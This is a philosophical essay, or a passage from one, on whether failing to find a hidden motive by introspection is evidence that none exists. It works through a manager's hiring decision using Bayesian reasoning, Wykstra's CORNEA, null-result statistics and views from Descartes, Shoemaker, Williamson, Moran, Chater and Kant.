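# Whether finding no hidden motive or belief in oneself is evidence that there is none

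## What does it mean to look for a hidden motive and find none?

People sometimes suspect that they judged a person or a question for a reason other than the one they gave. A juror might wonder whether he believed a witness because she had a pleasant voice, or a reviewer whether envy had something to do with a harsh review. The natural way to check is to look inward for the suspected motive. Often people don't find it, and they then tend to drop the suspicion. Several disciplines bear on whether they are right to do so. Philosophers disagree about how much people can know of their own minds, and psychologists have tested how well people can say what influenced them. Probability theory specifies exactly when failing to find something is a reason to think it is absent.

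A manager interviews a man for a post on her team and turns him down. She writes on the form that he gave vague answers about how he had handled late projects. That evening she realizes that he looked and talked very much like a former colleague she disliked, and she wonders whether the likeness decided it. She goes back over the interview, recalls how she felt when the applicant walked in, and asks herself whether the thought "I rejected him because he reminded me of that man" rings true. It does not. She knows she still dislikes the former colleague, but she can find nothing that connects the dislike with her decision, so she concludes that there was no connection.

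Her worry has some basis. Lord Neuberger, then President of the UK Supreme Court, gave an example from his own experience in a speech on judicial ethics. According to the New Law Journal's *Judicial bias and preconceptions* (2016), he once found himself justifying the inconsistencies in an elderly man's unconvincing evidence because the man's mannerisms reminded him of his own father, who had recently died.

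Neuberger noticed, but other people do not, and the law allows for that. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), an applicant said that the company had refused him a job because he had earlier brought race discrimination claims. The House of Lords held that he did not have to show that knowledge of those claims had consciously motivated the people who rejected him. Lord Nicholls went beyond the facts of the dispute in remarks that the case summary *Bias may not be intentional* reproduces. He said that an employer may "genuinely believe" that an applicant's race had nothing to do with the rejection, and a tribunal may still properly infer that race was the reason. The tribunal cannot observe the employer's thoughts, so it usually has to work from the surrounding circumstances.

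### A dislike, an association, a cause

The manager's question runs three different things together.

She may be looking for a state of mind, such as a feeling, a belief or a wish. Her dislike of the former colleague is one, and a belief that people like him are unreliable would be another. Or she may be looking for an association, which is a link between two ideas that makes one tend to call up the other. A certain drawl might make her think of unreliability even if she would sincerely call it nonsense that men with drawls let people down. The association could also remain long after the dislike had faded. But she most wants to know whether there is a causal link, meaning that the dislike or the association helped bring about her judgement of this applicant.

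The word "motive" covers both the state and the causal link, so people can easily mistake the first for the second. The philosopher Pablo Hubacher Haerle illustrates the ambiguity in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives* with a detective story. The gardener may have a motive for the murder although the butler did it. Having a motive in this sense means only that killing the victim would have made sense for the gardener. Someone who wants to know her own motives also wants to know whether they influenced her. Hubacher Haerle borrows an example from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, in which a person signs a petition partly out of admiration for the man promoting it. She knows that admiration is no ground for signing, but she is sure that it was one of the things that most influenced her. If her admiration in fact played no part, she is mistaken, however much sense it would have made. The manager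 plainly has a motive in the gardener's sense, and she is trying to find out whether it had any effect.

She can therefore be right about the state and wrong about what it caused. Suppose she says, "I couldn't stand the man, but that had nothing to do with it." The first half is true, but the second may be false. Perhaps the likeness made her impatient, so she interrupted the applicant sooner than she would have someone else, and his answers were vague because she had cut them short.

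Someone can also be wrong about whether she dislikes a person and still be right that dislike didn't affect her decision. Suppose she turns down a former colleague for a job and tells herself she never minded him, though anyone in the office could say that she changed desks to get away from him. If the job required a licence he didn't have, and she turned down everyone without one, she is right that her dislike played no part.

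People can also believe they have mental states that they do not have, so suspecting a hidden motive needs support as much as denying one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* gives the example of Kate, who wrongly comes to believe, on her therapist's word, that she resents her mother. A conscientious manager might similarly talk herself into believing that the likeness swayed her when it did not.

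Finding a good reason for her decision doesn't help the manager much either. Hubacher Haerle argues against what he calls "the myth of the one true motive", the assumption that every action has a single true cause. The vague answers and the likeness may both have influenced her. Or the likeness may have made the answers sound vaguer than they would have from somebody else, in which case what she wrote on the form is true but leaves out how she came to think it. Hubacher Haerle defends people's self-knowledge on these grounds. Someone who names one real cause of her action can know a motive of hers even if she misses other causes, since no explanation gives all of them. That seems right about the vague answers. But the manager was asking whether the likeness also influenced her, and a true belief about one cause leaves that open.

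The word "decide" in her question is ambiguous. The likeness might have added a little weight to a refusal she would have issued anyway, or made the difference between yes and no. In *Nagarajan* the Lords were concerned with an unconscious influence that substantially affected the decision. The manager might reasonably care even about an influence too slight to change the outcome if she has forty more applicants to see.

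A hidden influence, then, is a motive, belief or association that affects a person's judgement without the person knowing that it does. The manager's dislike is a hidden influence if it swayed her and she is aware of the dislike but not of its effect. Even a resentment she has never admitted to herself is not a hidden influence on a decision it did not affect.

### What she does when she looks

Introspection is forming beliefs about one's own mind by attending to it, in a way available only in one's own case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* explains that a person can usually tell whether she is happy without observing her own behaviour, though she would have to observe somebody else's to tell whether they are happy. A woman who discovers that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected, since anyone else in the room could have learned it the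 same way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), philosophers normally use the word only for states and processes that are going on now or have only just passed. We cannot know by introspection alone what we were thinking on yesterday's walk, although we may be able to introspect a vivid memory of it. The manager's interview ended hours ago, so strictly speaking she can introspect only her current dislike of the colleague, her current feeling about the applicant and her memory of the afternoon. She can reach the judgement itself only through that memory, and a moment's irritation at two o'clock may have left no trace by nine.

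People use the word "introspective" more loosely in ordinary speech. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone thinking about why they abandoned a relationship last month. The manager's evening is introspective in this looser sense, a mixture of attention and recollection, perhaps with some guesswork about what is likely to sway a person like her.

An inward search is a person's deliberate attempt to find out, by introspection, what influenced one of their own judgements. The search is empty if the person finds no hidden influence. The manager's search was empty in this sense. She found an old dislike and a respectable reason for the refusal, among other things, but she looked for a connection between the dislike and the refusal and found none.

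Other kinds of inquiry into oneself fall outside the definition. She could pull out the files on her last thirty interviews and compare her marks with those of the colleague who sat in on them. She might learn a good deal about her own leanings that way, but so could anybody else with access to the files. Similarly, the philosopher Jules Holroyd (2014) points out that people could become aware of implicit bias (bias that works through automatic associations) by observing their own actions, even if they cannot detect it by introspection. A search that finds nothing has not covered any of this evidence from records or behaviour.

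Someone who says she found no influence on her judgement is describing her search, but if she concludes that there was no influence, she is making a claim about how the judgement came about. The Internet Encyclopedia's example of a jealous lover shows a similar difference for a state. She may fail to recognise her jealousy and so have no belief about it, or she may falsely believe that she is not jealous. The manager went from finding no connection to believing that there was none, and the question is whether she was justified in doing so.

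### Proof, some evidence, or none

One answer is that her finding no influence proves that the likeness had no effect. That follows only if she could not miss such an influence when she looked for it. Philosophers call a similar thesis about mental states self-intimation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a self-intimating state as one that a person cannot be in without knowing that she is in it.

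The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge calls the same idea "omniscience" and defines it alongside infallibility, which is the impossibility of being wrong when one believes one is in a certain state. The two are easy to confuse, but only omniscience would help the manager. If she were infallible, she would have every resentment she believed she had, but she could also have many others and not find any of them.

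Even if she knew every feeling and belief she had during the interview, she might not know which of them produced the refusal. Finding no hidden motive would prove there was none only if she also had complete knowledge of what caused what.

A more modest answer is that the empty search is some evidence that the likeness had no effect. People do sometimes notice such an influence in themselves, as Lord Neuberger did. If the manager would have had a fair chance of noticing the influence had it been there, finding nothing gives her more reason than before to think it was absent. The better that chance, the stronger the reason. But "some evidence" can mean anything from a faint hint to near certainty, so this answer doesn't settle whether she may stop worrying.

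Finding nothing may also be no evidence at all, if she was just as likely to find nothing whether or not the likeness had swayed her. A man with no sense of smell can't learn whether milk is sour by sniffing it, however hard he tries. Some definitions in psychology suggest that she might be in a similar position. Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji originally defined implicit attitudes as traces of past experience that are "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified)", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias*. If the manager has such an attitude, we would expect her not to identify it correctly. But a definition can't establish that her associations fit it, and experiments are needed to find out whether people can detect the associations they have.

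The answer may differ for mental states and for the causal links between those states and people's decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists beliefs, desires and conscious experiences as the standard examples of what people can introspect, though many philosophers accept that some beliefs and desires are unconscious. Whether people can introspect the bases of their decisions is more doubtful. The same entry includes these bases, along with unconscious motives, among the things people are often said to learn about in themselves much as they learn about them in others.

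There is some reason to expect this difference. The manager can attend to her dislike and to her opinion of the applicant, but whether her dislike shaped her opinion depends on how the interview would have gone if the applicant had looked like somebody else. She may not be able to learn that from what she felt, however closely she attends to it. People do often miss the causes of their judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that psychologists and philosophers now tend to accept that people have at best a modest advantage over outside observers in assessing these causes.

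Suppose the manager has no advantage over a colleague who knows the facts. When she asks herself whether the likeness swayed her, she has to guess, as the colleague would. Her "no" would mean that the explanation seems unlikely to her. A well-informed guess can still be better than nothing, but it lacks the special authority that people tend to give to someone's report about their own mind.

Keeling (2021) takes a less bleak view of causal links in *Knowing our Reasons*, arguing that people at least sometimes learn why they hold an attitude or perform an action in a distinctively first-personal way. If that is correct, a search like the manager's can succeed, though such searches may still fail often.

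## When is failing to find something evidence that it is not there?

If searches like the manager's sometimes succeed but often fail, how much she can learn from finding nothing depends on how often they fail. According to a familiar motto, however, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." People usually credit it to the astronomers Martin Rees or Carl Sagan, though William Wright wrote a version of it in 1888. Sagan used it against the argument that there is no intelligent life on other planets because nobody has found any. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) also quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, who used it when United Nations inspectors had not found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. If the motto is right, the manager's evening of looking gave her no reason to drop her suspicion.

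The philosopher Jonathan Adler, whom Stephens cites, calls the motto "false in both detail and in spirit". One of his counterexamples is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dog fails to bark on the night of a crime. The dog would have barked at a stranger, so Holmes takes its silence as evidence that the culprit was somebody it knew. Stephens adds that if there are no bear tracks in the snow around his cabin, he has reason to think that no bear has visited recently.

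But the motto suits other cases well. The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses a fishing net that cannot catch fish smaller than its holes. Someone who draws the net through a lake and finds only large fish has learned nothing about whether the lake holds small ones, because the catch would look the same whether all the fish in the lake were large or half of them were small.

Holmes can draw a conclusion from the silence because a stranger would have made the dog bark, whereas the catch would have been the same with or without small fish. The logician Douglas Walton, again as Stephens reports him, says such an inference depends on the premise that if a thing were there, I would have evidence of it. If I have no such evidence, I can conclude that it isn't there. The argument is valid, but its premise is rarely true without exception. Dogs can sleep through burglaries, and fresh snow can cover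 tracks. The manager can say at most that she would probably have noticed any influence the likeness had on her, so she needs to reason with probabilities.

Sagan may have meant only that failing to prove a thing does not prove its opposite, and Stephens agrees with that. He also accepts the motto when nobody has looked. If nobody has checked a drug for harmful side effects, the lack of evidence of harm is no reason to think the drug is safe. The manager would be in the same position if she had never asked herself about the likeness, but she did ask, so she at least has a result to interpret.

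### How far an empty search should move her

Three probabilities determine the answer. The prior, p, is the probability of a hidden influence before she looks. The miss rate, m, is the probability that she finds nothing when there is an influence. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that she reports an influence when there is none.

Suppose a thousand managers are in her situation and the likeness swayed 300 of them, so p is 0.3. (All of these figures are invented.) Each manager looks inward. Of the 700 it did not sway, one in ten wrongly concludes that it did, so f is 0.1 and the other 630 find nothing. The number of swayed managers who find nothing depends on the miss rate.

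| Miss rate | Likeness mattered, search empty | Likeness did not matter, search empty | Probability of an influence after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 630 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 240 | 630 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 270 | 630 | 0.30 |

The last column is the number of managers who missed a real influence, divided by the number who found nothing. With a miss rate of 0.1, for instance, that is 30 out of 660. In general, a fraction pm of all the managers have a hidden influence and miss it, while a fraction (1 − p)(1 − f) have none and rightly find none. So

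P(hidden influence | empty search) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability after an observation. If the manager would miss only one influence in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability of an influence from 0.3 to 0.05, and she can reasonably stop worrying. The probability falls only to 0.28 if she would miss eight in ten.

The managers in the bottom row report an influence one time in ten whether or not there is one, so neither a report nor the lack of one is evidence of anything. If they never raised false alarms (f = 0) but still missed nine influences in ten, an empty search would be weak evidence that there was no influence. It would lower the probability of one from 0.3 to about 0.28.

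She therefore has to compare the miss rate, m, with 1 − f, the probability of finding nothing when there is nothing to find. Dividing m by 1 − f gives the likelihood ratio of an empty search. With a miss rate of 0.1, the ratio is 1/9. Multiplying her starting odds of 3 to 7 by 1/9 gives odds of 1 to 21, or a probability of about 0.05, as before. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If people under a hidden influence are less likely to report one than people who aren't, the ratio exceeds 1, and an empty search makes the influence more probable.

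Her confidence should also depend on the prior probability of the influence, so she can't be 90 per cent sure it is absent just because she would notice it nine times out of ten. Suppose that the likeness had swayed 800 of the thousand managers. With a miss rate of 0.1, 80 of them would find nothing, as would 180 of the 200 whom it had not swayed. The probability of an influence after an empty search would then be 80 out of 260, or 0.31, which is higher than the 0.28 after the much poorer search when the influence was less common.

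She must also take everything she knows into account when estimating these numbers. Stephens imagines staying at the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. Bears normally leave tracks, but with this friend there, the snow will be smooth whether or not a bear has come, so smooth snow is no longer evidence against bears. The seven hours between the manager's interview and her search may have a similar effect. If a flash of irritation would have faded from memory by then, she should raise her estimate of m.

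### What she would have made of finding something

Suppose a friend tells the manager, "Finding a connection would have been a reason to suspect yourself, but finding none means nothing." The friend's position is inconsistent, even though it sounds cautious.

Write H for the hidden influence and E for her finding a trace of it. The probability of H before she looks has to satisfy

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

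The right-hand side is an average of the two probabilities she might end up with, each weighted by the chance that she ends up with it. An average of two different numbers lies between them. So if finding a trace would raise the probability of H, finding none must lower it, provided that either outcome could happen. This result is usually called conservation of expected evidence. It means that the probability she should expect to have after looking, averaged over what she might find, equals the one she has now.

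Among the managers who miss eight influences in ten, 60 of the 300 whom the likeness swayed find a trace of it, and 70 of the other 700 think they do. A manager who reports an influence should therefore raise her probability that the likeness swayed her from 0.3 to 60 out of 130, or 0.46. The 870 who find nothing should lower theirs to 0.28. The average is still 0.3, because the large rise for a few managers balances the small fall for many.

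Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses the name "risk principle" for a closely related theorem, that a test can count in favour of a hypothesis only if it could also count against it. This raises a problem for the manager as well as her friend. Perhaps she would have dismissed any connection she found, telling herself that she was being over-scrupulous. Finding no connection can lower her suspicion only if finding one would have raised it. Before she looks, she can ask herself whether finding a connection would make her more suspicious. If it would not, looking won't help her settle the question.

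LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality, corrects the motto in similar terms, saying that absence of evidence is evidence of absence when the evidence is "expected, but not present". That is true, but the theorem also applies when the searcher did not expect to find anything. The managers with a miss rate of 0.8 would probably have found nothing even if the likeness had swayed them. Their empty searches are still slight evidence that it did not, because finding nothing was a little more probable without the influence than with it.

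All this shows which way the probability moves, but not how far. Stephens says his own argument against the motto has the same limit, and adds that a person may have plenty of other evidence pointing the other way. Strevens goes further and says that without some agreement on the degree of confirmation, agreement on its direction is "worthless". His example, taken from Sober, is a search for fossils of an animal intermediate between two species. An expedition digs where it planned to dig and finds none. That result was practically certain if the animal never existed. If it did exist, the chance of finding none depends on how the animals lived, how often their remains turned into fossils, and whether any of those fossils lay where the expedition dug. Scientists who disagree about these things can all accept that the failure counts against the animal's existence, but they still can't tell whether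 it probably never existed or whether they should have looked much harder.

The manager has the same trouble with her miss rate, and she could deal with her uncertainty by averaging. Suppose she thinks that perceptive people miss one influence in ten in themselves and others miss eight in ten, and she is 90 per cent sure that she is perceptive. Her overall miss rate is then 0.17, and after an empty search the probability of an influence is about 0.07. A colleague who is 90 per cent sure that the manager is one of the less perceptive people would put the manager's miss rate at 0.73 and the probability at about 0.26. (Both calculations assume that the likeness sways the two kinds of people equally often and that they raise false alarms equally often.) The two agree about the prior and what happened that evening, and disagree only about how well the manager knows herself.

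Strevens uses this kind of disagreement to partly defend the motto. Sober had charitably read it as saying that absence of evidence is usually only very weak evidence of absence. Strevens objects that this reading makes the statisticians who repeat the motto look disingenuous, since they would be asserting something they know to be false. He proposes that they mean absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence, because investigators can't agree on how much weight to give it. He admits that this leads to a rather extreme doctrine, on which no amount of fruitless searching would count scientifically against a thing's existence unless the search had covered everywhere the thing could be.

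That seems too strict as a rule for all searches. Investigators can sometimes test a method on cases where they already know the answer and count how often it misses, which gives them a number to agree on. But the manager has only her memory of the interview and has made no such count. She has to estimate the miss rate from her own opinion of her self-knowledge, which is part of what is in doubt.

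### Would the evening have gone differently?

Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about an inference with the same form as the manager's. William Rowe described a fawn that is badly burned in a distant forest fire and lies in pain for days before it dies. However hard we look, we can see no good served by this suffering that would justify God in allowing it. Rowe concluded that there probably is no such good, and he used this to argue that there is no God.

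Stephen Wykstra replied to Rowe in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering* (1984). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, that paper brought skeptical theism back into contemporary debate. Skeptical theists doubt that human beings are in a position to see what reasons God would have. Wykstra's principle is the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access, or CORNEA. It holds that a person may say that something appears to be so only if it is reasonable for her to believe that, were it not so, her situation would probably look different to her. *Foundations of Skeptical Theism* (Wykstra and Perrine 2012) illustrates this with a doctor who drops a hypodermic needle on the floor, examines it closely and announces that there appear to be no viruses on it. He is not entitled to say this, because viruses are too small to see and the needle would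 look clean either way. Wykstra thinks that Rowe is in the doctor's position, because if God exists, we should expect God's reasons often to be beyond us.

The manager can apply the same test to herself. She may say that the likeness appears to have had no effect only if she can reasonably believe that her search would probably have found something if it had swayed her. Wykstra and Perrine interpret the "probably" as a conditional probability below 0.5. In the manager's case, this is her miss rate, the probability that her search finds nothing when there was an influence. She passes the test if she can reasonably believe that she would miss fewer than half of such influences, so she would pass with a miss rate of 0.1 but not with one of 0.8.

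But at 0.8 her empty search still lowered the probability, from 0.30 to 0.28. So CORNEA seems to rest on a confusion between slight evidence and sufficient evidence. A person who fails the test may still have slight evidence, and if so, she is wrong to say that her search gave her none. Wykstra invited this objection by writing in 1984 that Rowe's observation was not "even weak evidence" for atheism. He later conceded that this claim went too far.

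Wykstra and Perrine reply that CORNEA restricts only what they call levering evidence, which is strong enough to move a reasonable person from suspending judgement to outright belief. For simplicity, they treat suspended judgement as a probability of around 0.5 and outright belief as a probability of 0.99 or more.

The formula supports them. If the manager starts at 0.5, misses half of all influences and never raises a false alarm, an empty search leaves the probability of an influence at one third. A higher miss rate, or any false alarms, would leave it higher still. Nobody who fails the test can therefore move from an open mind to confidence through the search alone. Passing the test is far from enough, since bringing the probability from 0.5 down to 0.01 with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 would require her to miss fewer than one influence in a hundred.

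Some skeptical theists go beyond the modest version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Peter van Inwagen what it calls the "No Weight Thesis", the claim that considerations about evil do not disconfirm theism at all. The corresponding claim about the manager is that her search provided no evidence at all, which is true only if m equals 1 − f exactly. If the two are merely close, the search is weak evidence, so someone can have good reason to call it weak but no reason to call it worthless.

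Justin McBrayer attacks CORNEA with a lottery example. A man has a ticket but no idea how many others there are, so he suspends judgement about whether he will win. Then he learns that there are a million tickets and concludes that he will lose. His inference is surely sound. But McBrayer says the man would have learned the same thing if he were about to win, so by CORNEA his evidence should not count.

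Wykstra and Perrine answer that McBrayer has misread the "if". McBrayer imagines a world as much like ours as possible except that the man wins, and asks what the man would see there. Wykstra and Perrine instead ask how probable the evidence is, given that he wins. Before the man knew the size of the lottery, supposing that he held the winning ticket should have made him expect a small one, so a million tickets would have surprised him. Merlussi and Miranda, in *What's wrong with the counterfactual-based objection to CORNEA?*, argue that this reply has a gap and that it ultimately depends on a particular theory of what such "if" sentences mean. Even if they are right, this makes little difference to the manager. She needs only the probability of finding nothing given that there is an influence, and she can estimate that from how often people in her position miss one, without settling what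 would have happened in the nearest possible world.

CORNEA also doesn't apply to evidence that comes from outside the search. *Confirmation theory and the core of CORNEA* argues that even if our failure to explain certain evils is not strong evidence against theism, the evils themselves might be. Similarly, the interview may be informative even if the manager's failure to find a connection is nearly worthless as evidence. If a recording shows that the applicant's answers were no vaguer than those of the people she hired, she has reason for suspicion whatever her search turned up.

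### Studies that were too small to find anything

Statisticians face a version of the manager's problem whenever an experiment finds no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no effect. A result that fails this test is called a "null result", and people often take it to show that there is no effect.

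Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) explain in *Replication of "null results"* why failing to find an effect doesn't necessarily mean there is none. A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of some assumed size if the effect is real. A study with 80 per cent power will miss such an effect 20 per cent of the time. A study with less power will miss it more often, which makes a null result harder to interpret.

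They recommend the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there is no effect divided by their probability if there is one. A Bayes factor well above 1 is evidence that the effect is absent. A value near 1 means that the data were about equally probable either way, so the researchers have learned almost nothing. The manager's equivalent is (1 − f)/m, the inverse of her earlier likelihood ratio. With her false-alarm rate of 0.1, it is 9 if her miss rate is 0.1, about 1.1 if her miss rate is 0.8, and exactly 1 if her miss rate is 0.9. By convention, 3 counts as substantial evidence and 10 as strong. She would reach 3 only if she missed no more than three influences in ten.

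The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated experiments from published cancer research, included 15 effects that it treated as null results. One of its criteria for a successful replication was that both the original study and the repeat were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met it. Pawel and colleagues instead looked for evidence that there was no effect. Only one of the 15 had a Bayes factor above 3 in favour of no effect in both studies, and four met a criterion based on testing whether the effect was small enough to ignore.

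Two of the pairs that met the project's criterion provided very different evidence. In one, the Bayes factors were 5 and 4.1 in favour of no effect. In the other, the samples were so small that both Bayes factors were close to 1 and leaned slightly towards an effect, so two null results gave almost no evidence that there was no effect. Similarly, a manager who looks inward twice in the same ineffective way and finds no hidden motive has little evidence that there is none.

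A study's power also depends on how large an effect the researchers assume. For three of the 15 effects the samples were large, with 514 observations in the original and 1,153 in the repeat. The data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero, but they were consistent with one too small to matter. The manager should likewise decide what size of influence she is looking for. She might well notice a dislike strong enough to turn a yes into a no, but have almost no chance of noticing one that made the applicant's answers sound slightly vaguer. In that case, finding nothing is decent evidence against the strong influence but almost none against the slight one.

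Pawel and colleagues also fault the project's criterion because researchers can nearly always meet it by running a study so small that it will rarely find anything. Similarly, a manager who would like to think well of herself can avoid finding a hidden motive by looking for only half a minute.

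## Would a hidden motive show itself to someone who looked?

If motives were self-intimating, nobody could have one without knowing it. Half a minute would then be long enough to look, the manager's miss rate would be zero, and finding nothing would prove that the likeness had not swayed her. On a weaker version, people know their motives only once they look for them. Finding nothing would still be proof for anyone who had looked carefully.

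Philosophers have mostly defended self-intimation for states of mind, such as beliefs and feelings. The manager already knows about her dislike, so a defence of self-intimation helps her only if it also covers causes.

### From Descartes to Williamson

Descartes wrote in 1641 that nothing can be in the mind without the mind being aware of it. He was replying to Antoine Arnauld, who had objected that an infant in the womb has the power to think but is not aware of it. Descartes answered that we are aware of each thought when we have it, even if we forget it at once, but need not be aware of the mind's powers until we use them. Locke made a similar claim when he argued against innate ideas in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He thought it close to a contradiction to say that a truth is imprinted on the soul of a child who has never perceived it.

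But both men also gave examples of people who did not know what was influencing them. In a letter of 1647 to the diplomat Pierre Chanut, Descartes recalled that as a boy he had loved a girl with a slight squint. For a long time afterwards he felt drawn to people with squints and did not know why. Locke described a man who feels sick at the mere word "honey" because he once ate too much of it. The man remembers the occasion, but Locke adds that if it had happened in childhood, the man would have had the same aversion and thought it natural.

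Descartes knew that he was attracted to these people, and Locke's man would know that he felt sick, but neither would know why. Descartes's story is close to the manager's, since in both a stranger looks like somebody from the past. So even the boldest proponents of self-intimation did not think it covered what the manager wants to know.

Sydney Shoemaker defended a more limited version in *On Knowing One's Own Mind* (1988) and later papers. He imagined a "self-blind" man, who is intelligent and rational and understands what beliefs are, but who can find out what he himself believes only by observing his own behaviour. If this man thinks it is raining, he won't say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", because he can see that this would be absurd. He can work out that he should say yes when asked whether he believes it is raining, if he would also say that it is raining. He can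 also see that people will cooperate with him better if he tells them what he believes. He therefore speaks and acts exactly like someone who knows his own beliefs, and Shoemaker concludes that we have no grounds for denying that he does know them. If so, self-blindness is impossible, and a rational person who has a belief and considers whether she has it will know that she does. Shoemaker made exceptions for beliefs that are not available to a person's reasoning, so his view allows for the repressed beliefs that Freud described.

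One might doubt the last step, since the man could perhaps learn to give the right answers without knowing that they were true. But even if Shoemaker is right about beliefs, his argument gives us no reason to think that someone couldn't be blind only to the causes of her beliefs, or even that such a person would be unusual. Imagine a woman who knows everything she believes and wants, but can find out what produced her beliefs only as an outsider would. If she said "He is unsuitable, and I think so partly because he looks like someone I dislike", she would embarrass herself, but her statement would not be absurd and could easily be true. She could also draw all the right conclusions from her beliefs without knowing how she came to have them. If she learned that the likeness had swayed her, she would have to reconsider, but being rational does not guarantee that she would learn it.

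Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that there is almost no state that people can always know they are in. His example is someone who feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. She pays attention all morning to how cold she feels. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. He adds the premise that if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. Her sensations and confidence hardly change in a millisecond. If she had stopped feeling cold by then, she would still be almost as confident that she felt cold, so her earlier belief would have been too unreliable to count as knowledge.

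Williamson imagines a woman who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. The supposition is that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. The premise about knowledge is that if she knows she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating these two steps from dawn leads to the false conclusion that she still feels cold at noon. Williamson keeps the premise and rejects the supposition. He concludes that at some point in the morning she feels cold and is not in a position to know it.

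Selim Berker replies in *Luminosity Regained* (2008) that the argument assumes a feeling and a person's belief about it are largely independent. Perhaps feeling cold consists partly in being disposed to believe that one feels cold. If so, the belief might end exactly when the feeling does. A follower of Shoemaker could say something similar.

The reply is much less plausible for causes. Suppose the manager interviews a long line of applicants, each looking very slightly more like her former colleague than the one before, from no resemblance at all to a near-perfect one. Somewhere along the line, the likeness starts to affect the marks she gives. She can't know that it has done so when it first does, because that applicant seems to her almost the same as the previous one, whose mark it didn't affect. It would be very odd to claim that a likeness can sway her only if she is disposed to believe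 that it does.

But Williamson's argument concerns borderline cases. The woman shivering at dawn can know that she is cold, and the argument is consistent with the manager always noticing an influence strong enough to turn a yes into a no. It rules out a miss rate of exactly zero, but it doesn't make a high rate likely.

### Thinking about the applicant instead

People often find out what they believe without looking inward. Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that if someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I think about the state of the world, just as I would if she had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency method, because I look through the question about my mind to a question about the world. Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that it works because a rational person's beliefs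 are up to her. When she makes up her mind whether there will be a war, she thereby settles what she believes about it.

The manager can use the method to find out whether she believes that the applicant was unsuitable. She thinks about him and about the job, decides that he was unsuitable, and so knows that she believes it. (Strictly, she learns what she believes now. Thinking it over may have changed her mind since the interview.)

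She can use the same method to ask why she believes it. She thinks about what counts against the applicant and remembers his vague answers about late projects. Those answers are a reason in the sense that they support her belief. His resemblance to her former colleague does not support it, so it will not occur to her as an answer, whether or not it swayed her. If all thousand managers used this method, the 300 whom the likeness had swayed and the 700 whom it had not would all reply "his answers were vague". The miss rate would be 1 and the false-alarm rate 0, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so the result would be no evidence about whether the likeness had swayed a manager.

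The method is better at finding influences that a person would defend. If the manager thinks men with a certain drawl are unreliable and is willing to say so, she will mention the drawl when she considers what counts against the applicant. But people usually suspect themselves of influences they would not defend, and the method misses those.

A defender of Moran might reply that the manager can make the vague answers her reason by reconsidering the whole application that evening and turning the man down because of them. This is a fair point about the new decision, but she originally asked about the one she made in the afternoon. The likeness may also have affected the new decision by influencing which of his answers she remembers and how vague they now seem to her.

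### If there is nothing to find

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater rejects the assumption made so far, that the manager has motives and beliefs she might or might not detect. He begins with Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train in Tolstoy's novel. Readers can argue about whether she wanted to die, but she is fictional, so there is nothing to discover beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater then imagines that Anna was real, survived, and was asked why she had jumped. He thinks her answers would be inventions too. On his view, the brain makes up thoughts, motives and explanations as it needs them, and has no store of hidden ones for people to consult.

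If Chater is right, nobody has unconscious resentments, so the manager learns nothing particular about herself by failing to find one. The applicant's likeness to her colleague could still have influenced her. Chater thinks that people are conscious only of the results of the brain's work, never of the process that produces them, and that each new thought is adapted from old ones, much as judges decide new cases by following precedents. The manager's past irritation with her colleague could be such a precedent. When she saw a similar face across the table, she might have reacted to it in a similar way and made sense of her unease by finding the applicant's answers vague.

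Chater thus rejects hidden motives and beliefs but accepts that memory and the situation influence us. His view also makes the manager's search less trustworthy. If he is right, when she asks herself whether the likeness decided it, she composes an answer that makes sense to her, and a conscientious person would readily accept "it had nothing to do with it" as the answer.

People who invent many of their explanations may still have hidden motives. Chater would say that the woman who changed desks to get away from a colleague was acting on the traces of earlier reactions. But if those traces reliably make her behave as though she dislikes him, it seems reasonable to say that she dislikes him, even if she has never thought so. The disagreement is then partly over what to call a motive, and on either view something in her past can influence her without her knowledge.

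### Kant on covert self-love

Kant asked a narrower question than the manager's, about people who have done the right thing and want to know whether they did it because it was right. His *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes someone who has made a great sacrifice to do her duty. She examines herself as keenly as she can and finds no motive except duty that could have been powerful enough to move her. Kant says she still cannot safely infer that the real cause was not "some covert impulse of self-love" (Allen Wood's translation). People like to flatter themselves that their motives were nobler than they were. Moral worth also depends on a person's inner principles, which she cannot see as she can see her actions, so even the most strenuous examination never fully uncovers her hidden motives. Philosophers call this Kant's opacity thesis.

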